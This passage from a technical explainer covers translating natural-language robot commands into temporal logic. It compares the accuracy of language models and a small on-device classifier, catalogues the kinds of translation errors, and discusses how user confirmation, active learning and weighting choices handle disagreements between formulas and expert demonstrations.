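Designers can avoid many of these mistakes by building formulas from common patterns instead of writing them from scratch. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) uses a library of such patterns, based on earlier collections for software and robot missions. For example, "avoid" stands for G ¬a, and "avoid until" for ¬a U b. Someone who picks a pattern and fills in the places can't forget the "always" operator (G), but they can still pick the wrong pattern or leave out one that the task needs.

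The translator makes these choices automatically. For "visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", a small classifier identifies a visit and a prohibition and matches each to its place. A fixed program then assembles the formula, so the syntax is always correct. A list of patterns can't cover nested formulas, so a second version builds them level by level, starting with the outermost operator.

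They tested both versions, along with two leading language models, on three sets of instructions:

- **Places and objects:** 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos.
- **Nested formulas:** 1,992 sentences whose formulas have structures absent from the classifier's training data.
- **Mine rover:** 599 commands built from a fixed set of patterns and then paraphrased by a language model.

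A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Places and objects | Nested formulas | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The large models run in a data centre, but the classifier is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, where it took about a second per instruction in the first and third tests.

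Translating commands into formulas is now quite reliable if the designer has fixed the patterns and propositions in advance, but 97.2% accuracy still means 17 wrong formulas among 599 commands. Nested formulas are still much harder. Bayat and colleagues found in their own tests that accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested.

Some of the errors occurred because the English sentences didn't express the requirements clearly. Bayat and colleagues had language models paraphrase literal descriptions of the formulas, then had people review the paraphrases that none of the tested models translated correctly. The reviewers rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

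Requirements written for real systems can also leave the timing implicit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case, its formula required an output to change immediately when the system entered a mode, although the original did not require an immediate change.

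Checking the syntax would catch few of these errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the mistakes in a set of failed translations, some of which contained several:

| Mistake | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formed | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
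| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

Wen and colleagues simulated the most common mistake, which is leaving something out of the specification. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model checker given a wrong formula can report no violation in an unsafe plan, which gives people false confidence.

### Asking the user

Several systems therefore involve the user before the robot acts. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm it. This should catch some errors, such as a wrong place name. But participants in the capture-the-flag study did no better with English text than with formulas, and they tended to accept what they saw. A user's confirmation is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right.

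*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that requests help when uncertain and gives a statistical guarantee on how often its formulas are correct. The guarantee depends on calibration examples, so it can weaken if the robot's user interprets ambiguous instructions differently from the person who supplied those examples.

Users can also judge behaviour instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner asks a teacher to label traces as acceptable or unacceptable and to answer questions in ordinary language. On the 3-by-3 grid, such a learner could show the route from the bottom right corner up through red. If the teacher rejects it, the learner can rule out "eventually goal" but keep "not red until goal" as a candidate. The answer provides information about a state the expert never visited, and the teacher doesn't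 have to read any logic. The method has not yet been tested with human users, who may give inconsistent answers.

Hurley and colleagues suggest a similar way to check a finished specification, in which a program searches for trajectories that only just satisfy it and shows them to the user. People would then not have to think of the cases that go wrong themselves, which was the part they found hardest.

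### When the formula and the expert disagree

Demonstrations sometimes violate the formula. The expert may have made a mistake, the formula may be too strict, or a label may be wrong, and each problem needs a different correction.

The recordings can help identify the cause. Suppose 5% of the cells labelled red are actually white, and the expert crosses a mislabelled cell in half of all runs but strays into a truly red cell in only 1%. If the expert crosses a cell labelled red in a single recorded run, there is about a 72% chance that the label is wrong. If the expert crosses it in both of two runs, the chance rises to 99%.

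A learner that takes the labels as given can't draw this conclusion. It treats every state from the expert's entry into the cell onward as a failure state, so the rest of the recording provides no direct guidance for a robot that has not failed. Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrations are consistent with the formula.

Innes and Ramamoorthy, by contrast, add a formula so that it can override the demonstration. In the pouring task, following the formula raised the imitation error from 0.0033 to 0.0293, which was the desired result.

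In all these methods, the designer decides how much each source counts. Wen and colleagues choose μ, Innes and Ramamoorthy choose η, and Li and colleagues choose how quickly the weight on imitation falls. The expert and people who will work near the robot may have no say, and they would find it hard to judge whether μ should be 0.01 or 0.1. A minimum probability of success is easier to discuss, because people can say whether one failure in ten runs is acceptable.

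A weight can also produce a compromise that nobody wants. In the earlier junction example, the expert took the detour around red in 7 of 10 runs, the formula required it every time, and the learner with a bonus took it in 84% of runs. If red is dangerous, the robot drives into danger in the other 16%. If the label is wrong, most of its detours are unnecessary. Before choosing a weight, the designer should therefore ask the expert why three runs went through red.
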